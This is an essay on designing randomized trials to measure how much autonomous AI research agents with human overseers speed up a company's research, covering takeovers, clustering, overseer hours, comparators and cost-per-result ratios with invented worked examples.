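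The release of a new model is one such event. Teams in a hypothetical trial of twelve-week projects that began in July 2026 with Fable 5 could have switched on September 1 to Fable 5.1, which scored twice as high on the science test. If the trial let them switch, it would estimate the effect of a policy of always using the newest model. Many companies follow that policy, so the result might be useful to them, but it would depend on which release dates happened to fall within the trial, and nobody could repeat it.

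If every project instead keeps the model it started with, the trial estimates the effect of Fable 5. The result will describe an older model by the time it appears, and the developer has to keep that model available. This is still the better choice for most trials because the result has a clear meaning. Projects that start after the release can use the new model if the experimenter randomly assigns them, as a separate group, to agents or the comparator. Each model is then compared with comparator projects from the same months. Comparing projects before and after September 1 would mix the effect of the new model with the effects of everything else that changed, including what the overseers had learned.

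Takeovers are harder to handle because they are a response to how the project is going. In a hypothetical trial, a company assigns 40 projects to agents with overseers and 40 to people working without agents. The agents finish 30 without a takeover, and reviewers accept 24 of the results. The other 10 are failing when the overseers take them over, and reviewers accept 6 of those. Reviewers accept 26 of the results from the people working without agents.

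| What the trial does with takeovers | Accepted results with agents | Accepted results without agents | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as part of the treatment | 30 of 40 (75%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 1.15 |
| Counts them as failures | 24 of 40 (60%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 0.92 |
| Excludes those projects | 24 of 30 (80%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 1.23 |

Counting takeovers as part of the treatment follows the addendum's treatment policy strategy. This strategy estimates what the company gains by giving projects to agents with a person ready to take over if a project is failing. A company usually wants this estimate, since it is unlikely to let a valuable project fail just to keep human work out of the agents' results. The time spent on takeovers must still be counted in the overseers' hours.

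The addendum's composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. Success then means an accepted result without a takeover, and the uplift of 0.92 shows that agents achieved this less often than people produced an accepted result of any kind. This doesn't show that the company would be better off without agents. Udinmwen reports a measure of this general type from OpenAI, which found that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That figure measures how independent the agents are, and gives little information about how much a team of people and agents gets done.

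The composite figure also doesn't show exactly what the agents would have achieved if nobody had been allowed to take over. They might have recovered in some or all of the ten projects, so their total could have been anywhere from 24 to 34. Estimating that total, which the addendum calls a hypothetical strategy, requires assumptions about events that never happened. A trial that forbids takeovers could measure the total directly, but it would have to let some projects fail.

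Excluding the projects with takeovers gives the figure most favorable to the agents, and it is also the least meaningful. Overseers take over projects that are going badly, so exclusion removes hard projects from the agents' side and leaves similar ones on the other. Suppose that ten of the projects without agents were just as hard, and that people succeeded in three of these and in 23 of the other 30. Then agents succeeded in 24 of the 30 easier projects and people in 23 of 30, an uplift of about 1.04 rather than the 1.23 that exclusion gives.

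An experimenter may have good reason to study only the projects that agents can finish without a takeover. The addendum's principal stratum strategy allows this by comparing the same kind of project in both arms. But nobody can observe which projects in the arm without agents would have needed a takeover if agents had done them. The experimenter has to infer this, for example from difficulty ratings made before the trial, so the accuracy of the answer depends on that inference.

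For most trials, then, the main result should count takeovers as part of the treatment, with the number of unaided successes reported alongside it. The experimenter must choose how to count takeovers before seeing any results, because the choice can change the result from a loss to a gain of nearly a quarter, as the three figures in the example show. The same rule should apply to the comparator. If a senior researcher rescues a failing project in the comparator, it would be unfair to count that as a success while counting the agents' rescued projects as failures.

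### A specification for one project

Here is a completed specification for an invented project. The company wants to know what it gains from giving such projects to agents when a person can rescue them.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Project | Reduce the memory needed to train a small language model by at least 20% without making its predictions worse |
| Model | Model M, version of August 3, at its highest effort setting |
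| Tools and scaffolding | The company's agent software, version 2.4, with one lead agent, up to eight helpers and the existing tests for the training code |
| Inference compute | Up to $12,000 |
| Experiment compute | Up to 5,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour is one chip-hour) |
| Attempts | Up to four within these budgets. The overseer picks one to submit, using test results but no advice from the reviewers |
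| Permissions | Agents may run code, start training runs and read published research. They may not change shared code, read other projects' files or contact other staff. The usual screening of actions stays on |
| Research question | The head of research sets the goal before random assignment. The agents choose the methods and experiments |
| Overseer | A researcher with at least two years' experience of training code. She reviews progress every Monday and Thursday, may answer questions and give written directions, and logs her hours |
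| Takeover | She may take over after a safety alert or two reviews in a row without progress. A takeover begins when she writes code or designs an experiment herself |
| Counting takeovers | The main analysis includes the final result. A separate count treats the project as a failure |
| New model | The project keeps the version of August 3 |
| Stopping rule | The project ends when the overseer submits a result, or after six weeks. If she has submitted nothing by then, it has no accepted result |

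Suppose the overseer notices in the second week that the agents are measuring memory incorrectly and tells them in writing to repeat the measurement. The specification allows this as ordinary direction. By the fourth week, two reviews in a row have shown no progress, so she rewrites part of the training code herself, and the reviewers accept the result. The project counts as a success in the main analysis and as a failure in the separate count. If she had rewritten the code in the second week, she would have broken the rule on takeovers. The experimenter would record the breach and keep the project in the analysis, because dropping it would bring back the problem with exclusion.

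## Choosing the unit and counting the overseer's work

The overseer in this specification reviews her project on Mondays and Thursdays, and she may well direct seven others. If she is ill for two weeks, all eight projects will suffer, so an experimenter who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident in the result. All eight also use her time. Before the trial starts, the experimenter has to decide what to assign at random and how to count the overseer's hours.

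### Five candidate units

| Unit | What the experimenter assigns at random | What she observes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Each task on a researcher's list | Time and quality for each task | People run several tasks at once, and some tasks exist only because agents do |
| Researcher | Each person, who works with or without agents throughout | Everything the person finishes in a fixed period | People refuse to work without agents, and their skill varies widely |
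| Project | Each research question on a list written in advance | Whether reviewers accept the result, and the time and money it took | Projects are few, and they share overseers, code and memory |
| Agent-plus-overseer team | Each group of people, who work with or without agents | The results of the team's projects | One person may belong to several teams |
| An overseer's whole set of projects | Each overseer, together with everything she directs | All her accepted results and all her hours | A company has few overseers, and each set takes months |

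The task is a suitable unit when a person does the work herself and uses AI for parts of it. Even then, the comparison is fair only if people attempt the tasks in both arms. In its late-2025 trial, METR (2026) found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI arm, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

METR has considered assigning whole people instead, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from holding back tasks they would hate to do by hand, but it would give them more reason to stay out of the trial, since they could lose access to AI for all of it. METR expects this design to increase bias in who takes part and to be worse at detecting effects. Working "with agents" can also mean very different things for different people. At OpenAI in mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more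 than $600 of inference a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

For autonomous work, the project is the best default unit. Companies hand whole projects to agents, and each project ends in a result that reviewers can judge by one standard. Nobody has to time the tasks within a project, so agents can divide the work in ways a person never would. The experimenter can write down all the questions before randomizing, and anyone able to take on the same question can serve as the comparator.

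A company that uses the project as its unit of comparison may have only thirty comparable projects in a year, and they will differ from one another far more than bug fixes do. More seriously, projects are rarely self-contained, because they draw on the same people and code. A trial of single projects also can't measure what the company gains when agents let one person run twenty projects instead of eight.

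How much these objections matter depends mostly on how many projects each overseer has. If overseers handle one or two each, in separate code, the company can assign individual projects and lose little. If they direct twenty each, it should assign each overseer together with all their projects, even though this leaves fewer units.

Randomly assigning teams to work with or without agents keeps the company from giving the agents its best people. But a team is a separate unit only while its members belong to no other team, so eight teams with the same overseer count as one unit, that overseer's set of projects.

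### Why twenty runs are not twenty projects

Extra runs of the agents are inexpensive, but they don't fully make up for a shortage of projects, because copies of one model have had the same training and tend to try the same things. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an example from the April project in which agents outscored two human researchers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each with a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing the weights of the training data. When Anthropic left out the starting points, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

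The starting points help, but agents may still converge on the same methods. In August 2026 Anthropic described agents that searched for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. One of these was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Of the methods the agents proposed for it, 98% used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

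Statisticians measure this kind of similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, r. It is the share of the total variation in results that lies between clusters, such as groups of runs on the same project. If r is 0, two results from one cluster are no more alike than any other two, and if r is 1, they are identical. When n results have correlation r with one another, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent results. Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, apply this factor to patients who share a therapist. Dividing n by the factor gives the number of independent results that would carry as much information:

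effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For twenty runs with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9. More runs would add almost nothing, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. If a company made twenty such runs on each of ten projects, its 200 results would give about as much information as nineteen independent ones. Nineteen projects with one run each would give about as much with about a tenth of the runs.

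Whether a shared model is a problem depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to know how well model M does on its projects, using model M throughout is the treatment, and results from different projects can still be independent. Repeated runs on one project are not independent, because they share that project's difficulty as well as the model's tendencies. If the company wants to know how well AI agents do in general, it has tested only one model, no matter how many projects it ran.

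The easiest solution is to count one result per project, the one the overseer submits. Similarly, in its study of Claude Code transcripts, METR (2026) advises analysts not to treat transcripts from the same person as independent observations.

### Projects that share an overseer

Medical researchers have long had to account for patients who share a therapist. *Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering* (Flight, Allison and colleagues, 2016) discusses a trial that compared acupuncture with usual care for back pain. Patients who saw the same acupuncturist were all affected by that person's skill and enthusiasm, while patients in usual care had no equivalent link. *The implications of noncompliance for randomized trials with partial nesting* points out that randomizing patients individually doesn't remove this clustering, because the clustering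 comes from how the treatment is delivered.

An agent trial has the same structure if five overseers each direct eight agent projects while forty researchers each do one comparator project. If the correlation between projects with the same overseer is 0.1, the forty agent projects provide as much information as 40 / (1 + 7 × 0.1), or about 24, independent projects. If two overseers directed twenty projects each, the figure would be about 14. The forty comparator projects would count as forty in both cases.

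In four medical trials that Flight and colleagues reanalysed, the correlation within clusters was below 0.05, and ignoring it made little difference. They warn that even a low correlation can matter when clusters are large. An overseer who picks among runs and redirects failing experiments may also shape results more than the health professionals in those trials did. Flight and colleagues recommend a statistical model that allows for differences between clusters in the treatment arm and treats each participant in the other arm as a cluster of one. An experimenter can use the same model by treating each overseer's runs as a cluster.

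The experimenter also has to decide whether an overseer may work in both arms. *Cost-efficient designs for three-arm trials with treatment delivered by health professionals* calls a design nested when each therapist delivers only one treatment. Researchers often choose this design to prevent contamination, where one treatment influences the delivery of the other, and it can reduce training costs. In agent trials, it stops an overseer from carrying the agents' ideas into comparator projects. The experimenter must then randomly assign the overseers to arms too, and with only five or six of them, chance may still put the best ones in the same arm.

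### How one project changes another

Clustering makes an estimate less certain, but the estimate can be wrong if one project affects another. Rubin's assumption rules out such effects, but agent projects can easily violate it by sharing code.

In a hypothetical trial, agent projects take six weeks and comparator projects would take ten, a speed uplift of 1.67. In the first week, one team of agents writes a faster data-loading program and adds it to the company's shared code. The comparator projects start using it and finish in eight weeks, so the measured uplift falls to 1.33. The agents appear less useful because their work also sped up the comparator projects. If they had broken the shared code instead, they would have slowed those projects and appeared more useful than they were.

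Memory has a similar effect within the agent arm. Anthropic's nine copies shared a forum for findings and a store for code, so a good idea from one could reach the other eight. The nine copies therefore form one unit. If agents keep notes from one project to the next, the tenth project may also be easier than the first, and the result will depend on the order of the projects.

Projects that share an overseer also share her attention, so they affect each other even when they have no code or notes in common. If one of her eight projects goes badly wrong and takes all of Thursday, the other seven wait. An agent project can also take time from a comparator project if she is responsible for both.

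Experimenters can prevent much of this by giving each project its own copy of the code, an empty memory and a fixed allowance of the overseer's time. But the trial then no longer tests normal practice at a company whose agents share what they learn. Such a company should group projects that share code and memory, assign whole groups at random and prevent sharing between groups.

### What counts as human work

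The overseer's time is easy to undercount because much of it comes before the agents start or after they finish. The hours in this example are invented and cover one project.

| Work | What it includes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Turning a broad aim into a question with a test of success | 3 |
| Giving context | Writing instructions, finding data and explaining earlier results | 5 |
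| Review | Reading plans, code and results, including reading by colleagues | 10 |
| Correction | Redirecting the agents, and any work during a takeover | 6 |
| Choosing among runs | Comparing all the attempts, including those she rejects | 4 |
| Repairing later faults | Fixing errors that anyone finds within twelve weeks of acceptance | 8 |
| Building the agent system | A share of the one-off cost | 4 |
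| Total | | 40 |

An experimenter who counted only review and correction would report 16 hours instead of 40. She needs to keep the same record for the comparator, since researchers also need briefing, colleagues read their work, and some of it turns out to be wrong. If the head of research frames every question before the draw, the time spent on framing is the same in both arms. Time spent rewriting a question so that agents can use it is extra time for the agent arm. The total should also include hours spent on failed projects, which affect the company's cost per result.

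Faults found later are the hardest item to record. Chan and colleagues propose that companies randomly sample AI-generated work and record what review each piece received, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. The proposal covers only AI-generated work, but a trial needs to check both arms in the same way and for the same number of weeks. Even then, the comparison may be uneven, because Chan and colleagues note that existing checks may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors. They also note that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper.

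Building the agent system takes time only once, and the share of that time assigned to each project depends heavily on how the company divides it. Suppose the system took 600 hours to build. Divided over the twenty projects in the trial, that is 30 hours each. Divided over the 150 projects the company expects to run before replacing the system, it is the 4 hours in the table. If a new model makes the software obsolete after forty projects, the actual figure is 15 hours. The company could also divide the hours by how much each project uses the system, so that a project with a hundred agents is assigned more than a project with one.

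The right choice depends on the decision the company faces. If it already has the system and is deciding whether to use it for one more project, it can ignore the work of building it and count only upkeep. If it is deciding whether to build one, it should include all the building work and show the result for several numbers of projects. METR's transcript study was strict in that it gave no credit for setting up agents but still counted the time people spent typing the setup instructions. That is reasonable for small adjustments, but with a large system it would count all the building work against the days when people did it.

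### Hours per project are a choice

An overseer with forty hours a week can give eight projects five hours each or twenty projects two hours each. The agents will run in either case, so the hours per project depend on how many projects the company assigns each overseer as well as on how much help the agents need. If a company reports that its agents need only two hours of human time a week per project, it may have assigned each overseer twenty projects.

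Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers accept 75% of the results when an overseer has eight projects and 45% when she has twenty. The lighter load is much better per project, but the heavier load produces more accepted results per overseer, nine instead of six. The heavier load also uses two and a half times as many agent projects and may let more errors through. A trial that assigns single projects at a fixed load would not show this trade-off.

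The load may also change after the trial. Suppose a company gives half of its projects to agents, with eight for each overseer, likes the result, and gives them the other half. If it doesn't train more overseers, each overseer now has sixteen projects and two and a half hours a week for each one, and the 75% success rate may no longer apply. The specification should therefore fix the number of projects per overseer. A company that wants to know how many projects an overseer can handle should randomly assign some overseers eight projects and others twenty.

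Evidence from open-source software suggests that review gets thinner as output grows. Bodkin and colleagues examined code review in 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Over that period, the median regular contributor's quarterly code output rose 183%. Human reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 on changes with no detectable AI use and 1.44 on changes with it.

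The share of changes that received any human review stayed about the same. It was about 78% in early 2024. In June 2026 it was 79% for changes without detected AI and 71% for changes with it. That gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight repositories by number of contributors. So reviewers still looked at most changes but commented less per line.

Comments per line fell partly because the changes got bigger. Based on the study's monthly counts, the average reviewed change without detected AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. Comments therefore fell by about a quarter per change, but by more than half per line. Some of the additional lines may need little review, since the count includes automatically generated files. But if longer changes need proportionally more reading, the number of comments did not rise to match.

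Accounts that submitted changes in bulk received much less review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, which they call fleet operators. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but 20% in June 2026. In repositories active throughout the study, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so much of the decline came from a shift towards other repositories. The researchers chose these accounts by volume alone and did not establish how many used AI.

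The study has no record of how many changes each reviewer handled, so it can't show that heavier loads caused the decline. A careful reviewer may also leave no comments, and the methods for detecting AI missed many uses of it. Still, the finding is a good reason to measure review quality in a trial rather than assume it stays constant. One way is to plant known errors in a sample of projects at each load, count how many the overseers catch, and remove any that remain before the results are used.

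People inside AI companies now direct a great deal of agent work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than people's total working time. An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, but somebody has to decide how much of the agent's output to read. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more.

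OpenAI has also measured how often its agents need help. An AI classifier sorted researchers' tasks by how long a person would need and judged whether the agents had succeeded. Over about six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI also reports that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. The figure for these longer tasks covers only successful ones, so it may not be comparable with Udinmwen's 46% for unaided work on shorter tasks.

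These figures show that human direction is still a substantial part of longer tasks, but they can't replace a record of hours. An intervention might be a one-line answer or an afternoon of debugging, and the figure for successes leaves out people who tried to rescue failed tasks. A low rate could mean that the agents did well or that nobody was watching. As Bodkin and colleagues observe, the rate also doesn't distinguish people who understood the code from people who saw a bad output and asked for another attempt.

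### Tracking the hours automatically

Overseers who switch between eight projects will struggle to keep accurate timesheets. Chan and colleagues suggest using an AI system to classify what is on a researcher's screen. Its categories could include directing AI, reviewing its output, debugging its behaviour, and ordinary research work such as designing experiments. For a trial, the classifier would also have to identify which project the work belongs to. Some work, such as repairing the agent system, serves all of an overseer's projects, so the experimenter needs a rule for dividing it, such as equal shares.

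The experimenter can test the software's labels against people's judgement. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, METR's researchers describe labelling 128 screen recordings by hand, 143 hours of video in all, for their early-2025 trial. Labelling every project in a long trial this way would be a lot of work, but two people could label a small random sample from each arm and compare their labels with the software's.

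Even accurate software would miss the time an overseer spends working out what is wrong with an experiment while walking home. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that time on screen doesn't measure mental effort, so an hour of reviewing unfamiliar code may be more tiring than an hour of writing it. A short daily note from each overseer could recover some of the missing hours. Tracking also raises privacy concerns, and people who know that software is timing their reviews may review more carefully than usual. Using the same software in both arms makes the comparison fairer. The company can reduce the pressure on staff by withholding individual records from their managers and giving the experimenter only project totals.

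## Choosing what to compare with: a worked example

Once the experimenter can record the hours and computing costs of an agent project, she has to decide what to compare them with. Medical researchers argue about the same choice. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health convened a panel on choosing comparators for trials of treatments such as psychotherapy and exercise programmes. The panel's report, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019), concludes that the best comparator is the one that best serves the trial's main purpose. The panel found that disagreements about comparators are often disagreements about purpose. If reviewers insist on a different comparator, the researchers may no longer be able to answer their original question.

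### Five comparators

A company that uses agents has at least five comparators to choose from, and each suits a different decision.

| Comparator | Decision it informs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same people with no AI | How much to credit AI of every kind for the company's progress | Many people refuse to work this way |
| The same people with AI assistance only | Whether to move projects from assisted researchers to agents | Assistance improves with every new model |
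| More researchers | Whether to hire people or pay for agents | New staff take months to recruit and train |
| More experiment compute | Whether to spend money on agents or on more experiments by existing staff | Extra compute helps only if people have experiments worth running |
| The project not done at all | Whether the project is worth its cost | There is no other output to divide by, so there is no ratio |

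In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with the model Mythos Preview compared with having no AI model at all, on projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much. The question is clear, but Anthropic can't use the answer to decide whether to replace AI assistance with agents, because it combines the gains from both.

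Assistance only is the equivalent of what medical researchers call usual care, the treatment that patients would ordinarily get. Usual care varies from one clinic to another, so *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, recommends that researchers describe what it includes. Researchers likewise need to specify a model version and a budget for "AI assistance", just as they do for the agents' side.

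The next two comparators require the company to convert the agents' gain into a number of researchers or an amount of compute, which takes more than a comparison of two arms. The last comparator, no project, applies to much real work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. A company in that position needs to compare about three-quarters of the work with a person doing it and the rest with no project.

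### When no researcher did the project

If agents did the project, "the same researcher without the tool" has no clear meaning, because the researcher only directed and reviewed the work. The phrase might mean that she does the whole project herself, though she may lack the skills and would have to drop her other projects. It might also mean that a colleague does it, that she does as much as she can in the hours she would have spent overseeing it, or that nobody does it. Each reading gives a different estimate of the agents' effect for the same project.

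The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, shows how much the answer can depend on the comparison. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which owns it, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Counting calendar days, three engineers working for a year is about 100 times the 11 days the rewrite took.

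But Sumner adds that the team would never have stopped other work for a year, and that the realistic alternative was to go on fixing bugs one by one. No speed ratio can be calculated against that alternative. The company would instead have to compare a more stable program, with 128 bugs fixed, with whatever else it could have done with Sumner's time and the $165,000. "Not doing the project" also needs to be defined, because the team's plan before the rewrite was to prevent the same kinds of bug with stricter coding rules in the old language.

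The comparator should therefore be something somebody could actually carry out, such as having a researcher from the same department take on the same question with an AI assistant and $10,000 of compute.

### Twenty projects and four ratios

In an invented trial, a company lists twenty comparable research questions. It randomly assigns ten to researchers with AI assistance and ten to agents with an overseer. An hour of anyone's time costs $200. Compute includes both inference and experiments.

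| | Assisted researchers | Agents with an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 10 | 10 |
| Human hours per project | 160 | 20 |
| Compute per project | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Total cost per project | $42,000 | $34,000 |
| Accepted results | 5 | 4 |
| Cost per accepted result | $84,000 | $85,000 |

The uplift per project is 4/10 divided by 5/10, or 0.8. If the company has one question and wants the best chance of an answer, it should give the question to a researcher.

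The agents look far better per human hour. The overseers spent 200 hours on four accepted results, or 50 hours each. The assisted researchers spent 1,600 hours on five, or 320 hours each. The uplift is 320/50, or 6.4. With 1,600 hours, overseers could direct eighty agent projects and expect 32 accepted results instead of five, but the compute would cost $2.4 million instead of $100,000.

Per dollar, the uplift is 84,000/85,000, or about 0.99, so the two arrangements are about equally good value. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track compute's share of research spending, because a rise could be a sign of automation. In this example, compute's share is 24% with assisted researchers and 88% with agents, although the cost of a result hardly changes.

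Finally, suppose the company can get only $300,000 of compute but has plenty of staff. That buys enough compute for ten agent projects, which would produce four accepted results, or thirty assisted projects, which would produce fifteen. The uplift is 4/15, or 0.27. The thirty assisted projects would take 4,800 hours of staff time, so this ratio applies only to a company that has those hours to spare.

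All four ratios treat the success rates as known, but in a real trial this small, those rates would be very uncertain. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%. The company would have to report that uncertainty with each ratio.

The ratio per dollar also depends on the price of an hour. Agents are cheaper if an hour costs more than about $204. At $300 an hour, a result costs $116,000 from assisted researchers and $90,000 from agents. At $150 an hour, the figures are $68,000 and $82,500.

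Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost roughly $4 an hour in inference. The agents were cheaper, but not by the 37-fold difference in hourly rates, because an hour of an agent's time does not buy the same thing as an hour of a person's. Each run had five agents working for up to 48 hours, which costs up to $960, while a researcher who used all eight of the hours allowed would cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips that trained the models. Chen and colleagues don't treat the study as a direct comparison of people and agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

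An agent's hour costs more when it includes experiments. In Anthropic's April 2026 project, nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $22 per agent-hour for compute and inference together (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

### Giving the researchers as much compute as the agents

In the invented trial, the agents had three times as much compute as the assisted researchers, so the two arms differ in compute as well as in who did the work. To separate the two effects, the company randomly assigns ten more questions to assisted researchers, with $30,000 of compute per project. They again spend 160 hours per project, and reviewers accept six results. The ten projects cost $62,000 each, so an accepted result costs $620,000/6, or about $103,000.

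| Uplift from agents | Compared with researchers given $10,000 of compute | Compared with researchers given $30,000 of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Per project | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Per human hour | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Per dollar | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| With compute limited to $300,000 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

Agents now look cheaper, at $85,000 a result against $103,000, but only because the comparator became more expensive. The extra $200,000 of compute for the researchers brought one more accepted result, which is poor value when the company can get a result for $84,000. If the company already gives its researchers $30,000 of compute each, it could save as much by cutting that compute as by switching to agents.

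Drug trials have a version of this problem. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that a new drug will look more effective than it is if the comparison group gets too low a dose of the old one. Giving the comparison group a lot of compute makes agents look worse on success but better on cost, so neither a large nor a small compute budget is the cautious choice on both measures.

Both comparators are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. Freedland and colleagues distinguish comparators that match the treatment in all but one respect, which help explain how it works, from realistic alternatives, which show whether it is worth adopting. The equal-compute arm is the first kind. With the same compute, agents got four accepted results and people got six, so the agents' larger budget had hidden part of the gap between them in the original comparison. To make a spending decision,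 the company should compare agents with the cheapest alternative it could actually use, which here is the researchers with $10,000.

Another option is to match total cost. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, evaluates AI assuming a combined budget for inference and experiments that roughly equals what a person would cost for the same work. In the invented trial, agents with an overseer would need $38,000 of compute per project to match the $42,000 cost of an assisted project. These data don't show what the additional $8,000 would achieve.

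### Why the scarce input decides

A company should use the ratio for whatever it can't readily get more of. If it has idle chips and no spare researchers, saving compute gains it nothing, while every researcher hour saved can go to another project. If it has spare researchers and no spare chips, the reverse is true. If it can buy both at the stated prices, money is the limit, and it should use the ratio per dollar.

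For hiring, the relevant ratio is usually the one per human hour. If a company can find only one more qualified person and can pay for the compute, it gets 6.4 times as many results when she directs agents as when she does assisted projects. Wen and colleagues describe alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, as similarly short of people, with far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. They expect the bottleneck to move towards designing the tests that agents' work has to pass. If they are right, the hours of people who can design such tests will become the scarce input, and a trial should count those hours separately.

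The ratio per dollar is the relevant one for budgeting. At 0.99, it gives the company no reason to switch in either direction, though a modest change in salaries or chip prices would make one option the better choice.

Forecasting the pace of research is harder because it requires knowing how much of each input the company has. Suppose it has 1,600 staff hours and $300,000 of compute each quarter. Without agents, its best plan is ten assisted projects with $30,000 each, for six accepted results. With agents alone, it would get four and leave 1,400 hours unused. It does best with nine assisted projects with $10,000 each and seven agent projects, which together use 1,580 hours and all of the compute and should yield 7.3 accepted results. Agents therefore speed up this company's research by a factor of about 1.2. A forecast based on the ratio per human hour would have predicted a factor of 6.4.

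Accepted results are also only one part of AI progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, another Redwood Research post, guesses that overall progress would double if every researcher worked about five times as fast. The post disputes a much more cautious estimate from Anthropic. Both estimates put the gain in overall progress well below the gain in researchers' speed, but how far below is uncertain.

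### Naming the comparator before seeing the data

A manager who wants a bigger budget for agents could quote the 6.4 from this trial, while a sceptic could quote the 0.27. Both figures are calculated correctly, but the first is 24 times the second. The experimenter can prevent this by naming the comparator and the main ratio before anyone sees the data. In medicine this is common but not universal. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites reviews of two samples of trial protocols from 2016, in which 76% and 83% explained the choice of comparator.

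The protocol for the invented trial might read: "We are deciding whether to move projects from assisted researchers to agents next year. We can hire and buy compute at current prices. The comparator is an assisted researcher with $10,000 of compute, and the main result is accepted results per dollar, with an hour priced at $200." The hourly price belongs in the protocol because raising it to $300 after the trial would change the uplift from 0.99 to 1.29.

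Sometimes the company can't run the comparator it wants, for instance because its staff won't work without AI. Freedland and colleagues advise modifying the comparator if that solves the problem, and otherwise reconsidering the purpose of the trial. A company that uses AI-assisted researchers as the comparator instead should stop claiming to measure the effect of AI as a whole.

The company can still report the other ratios, labelled as secondary. It should also publish the hours, compute and accepted results for each arm, so that readers limited by a different input can calculate the ratio that applies to them.

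## Measuring the effect in added researchers

A company that is short of people may want its results as a number of researchers rather than a ratio. The agents' headcount equivalent is the number of researchers the company would have to hire to get the same gain without agents. If 100 researchers with agents get as much done as 130 without them, the headcount equivalent is 30.

This measure suits agents that work alongside staff, because it doesn't require imagining the overseer doing the agents' projects herself. It is based on how large the company would have to be to get as much done without agents. It also accounts for the time staff spend overseeing agents, since that time reduces what they get done elsewhere.

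### Faster people and more people

AI can make every researcher work faster, which is a serial speedup, or it can add parallel labour, as hiring more researchers would. Doubling everyone's speed is worth more than doubling the staff, because many steps in research have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose a researcher needs a week to build a test, a week to understand its results and a week to design the next one. At twice the speed, she finishes in a week and a half. A second researcher can't design the next test until somebody understands the results, so two people may still need nearly three weeks.

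People who work together also take up each other's time. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". New staff have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows faster than the staff, from 45 pairs among ten people to 190 among twenty.

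Another loss comes from duplicated work. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this the "stepping on toes effect". Two researchers may independently find the same improvement to inkjet printers, or rival firms may race for the same patent. In their economic model, the flow of new designs depends on research effort raised to a power λ. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort produces fewer than twice as many designs.

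The same power gives a simple formula for a company's labour:

effective labour = s × N^λ

Here s is the speed of each researcher (1 is normal), N is the number of researchers, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Doubling everyone's speed doubles effective labour whatever λ is, but doubling the number of researchers at λ = 0.5 multiplies it by only 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

We can convert a speedup into an equivalent increase in staff by comparing a company whose N researchers work s times as fast with one that has k times as many researchers working at normal speed. The faster company has effective labour of s × N^λ, and the larger one has (kN)^λ, which equals k^λ × N^λ. The two amounts are equal when k^λ = s, so k = s^(1/λ).

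A speedup of 1.55 therefore has the same effect as multiplying the staff by 1.55^(1/λ), which is 2.4 at λ = 0.5 and 1.87 at λ = 0.7. For a company with 1,000 researchers, the headcount equivalent is about 1,400 added researchers at λ = 0.5 and about 870 at λ = 0.7.

The evidence on λ is too weak to settle a difference of that size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for research across the whole economy. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. Neither is specific to one AI company. A company's λ could be higher than the economy's because it can give its teams different work, which rival firms don't do for each other, or lower because its researchers share code and managers.

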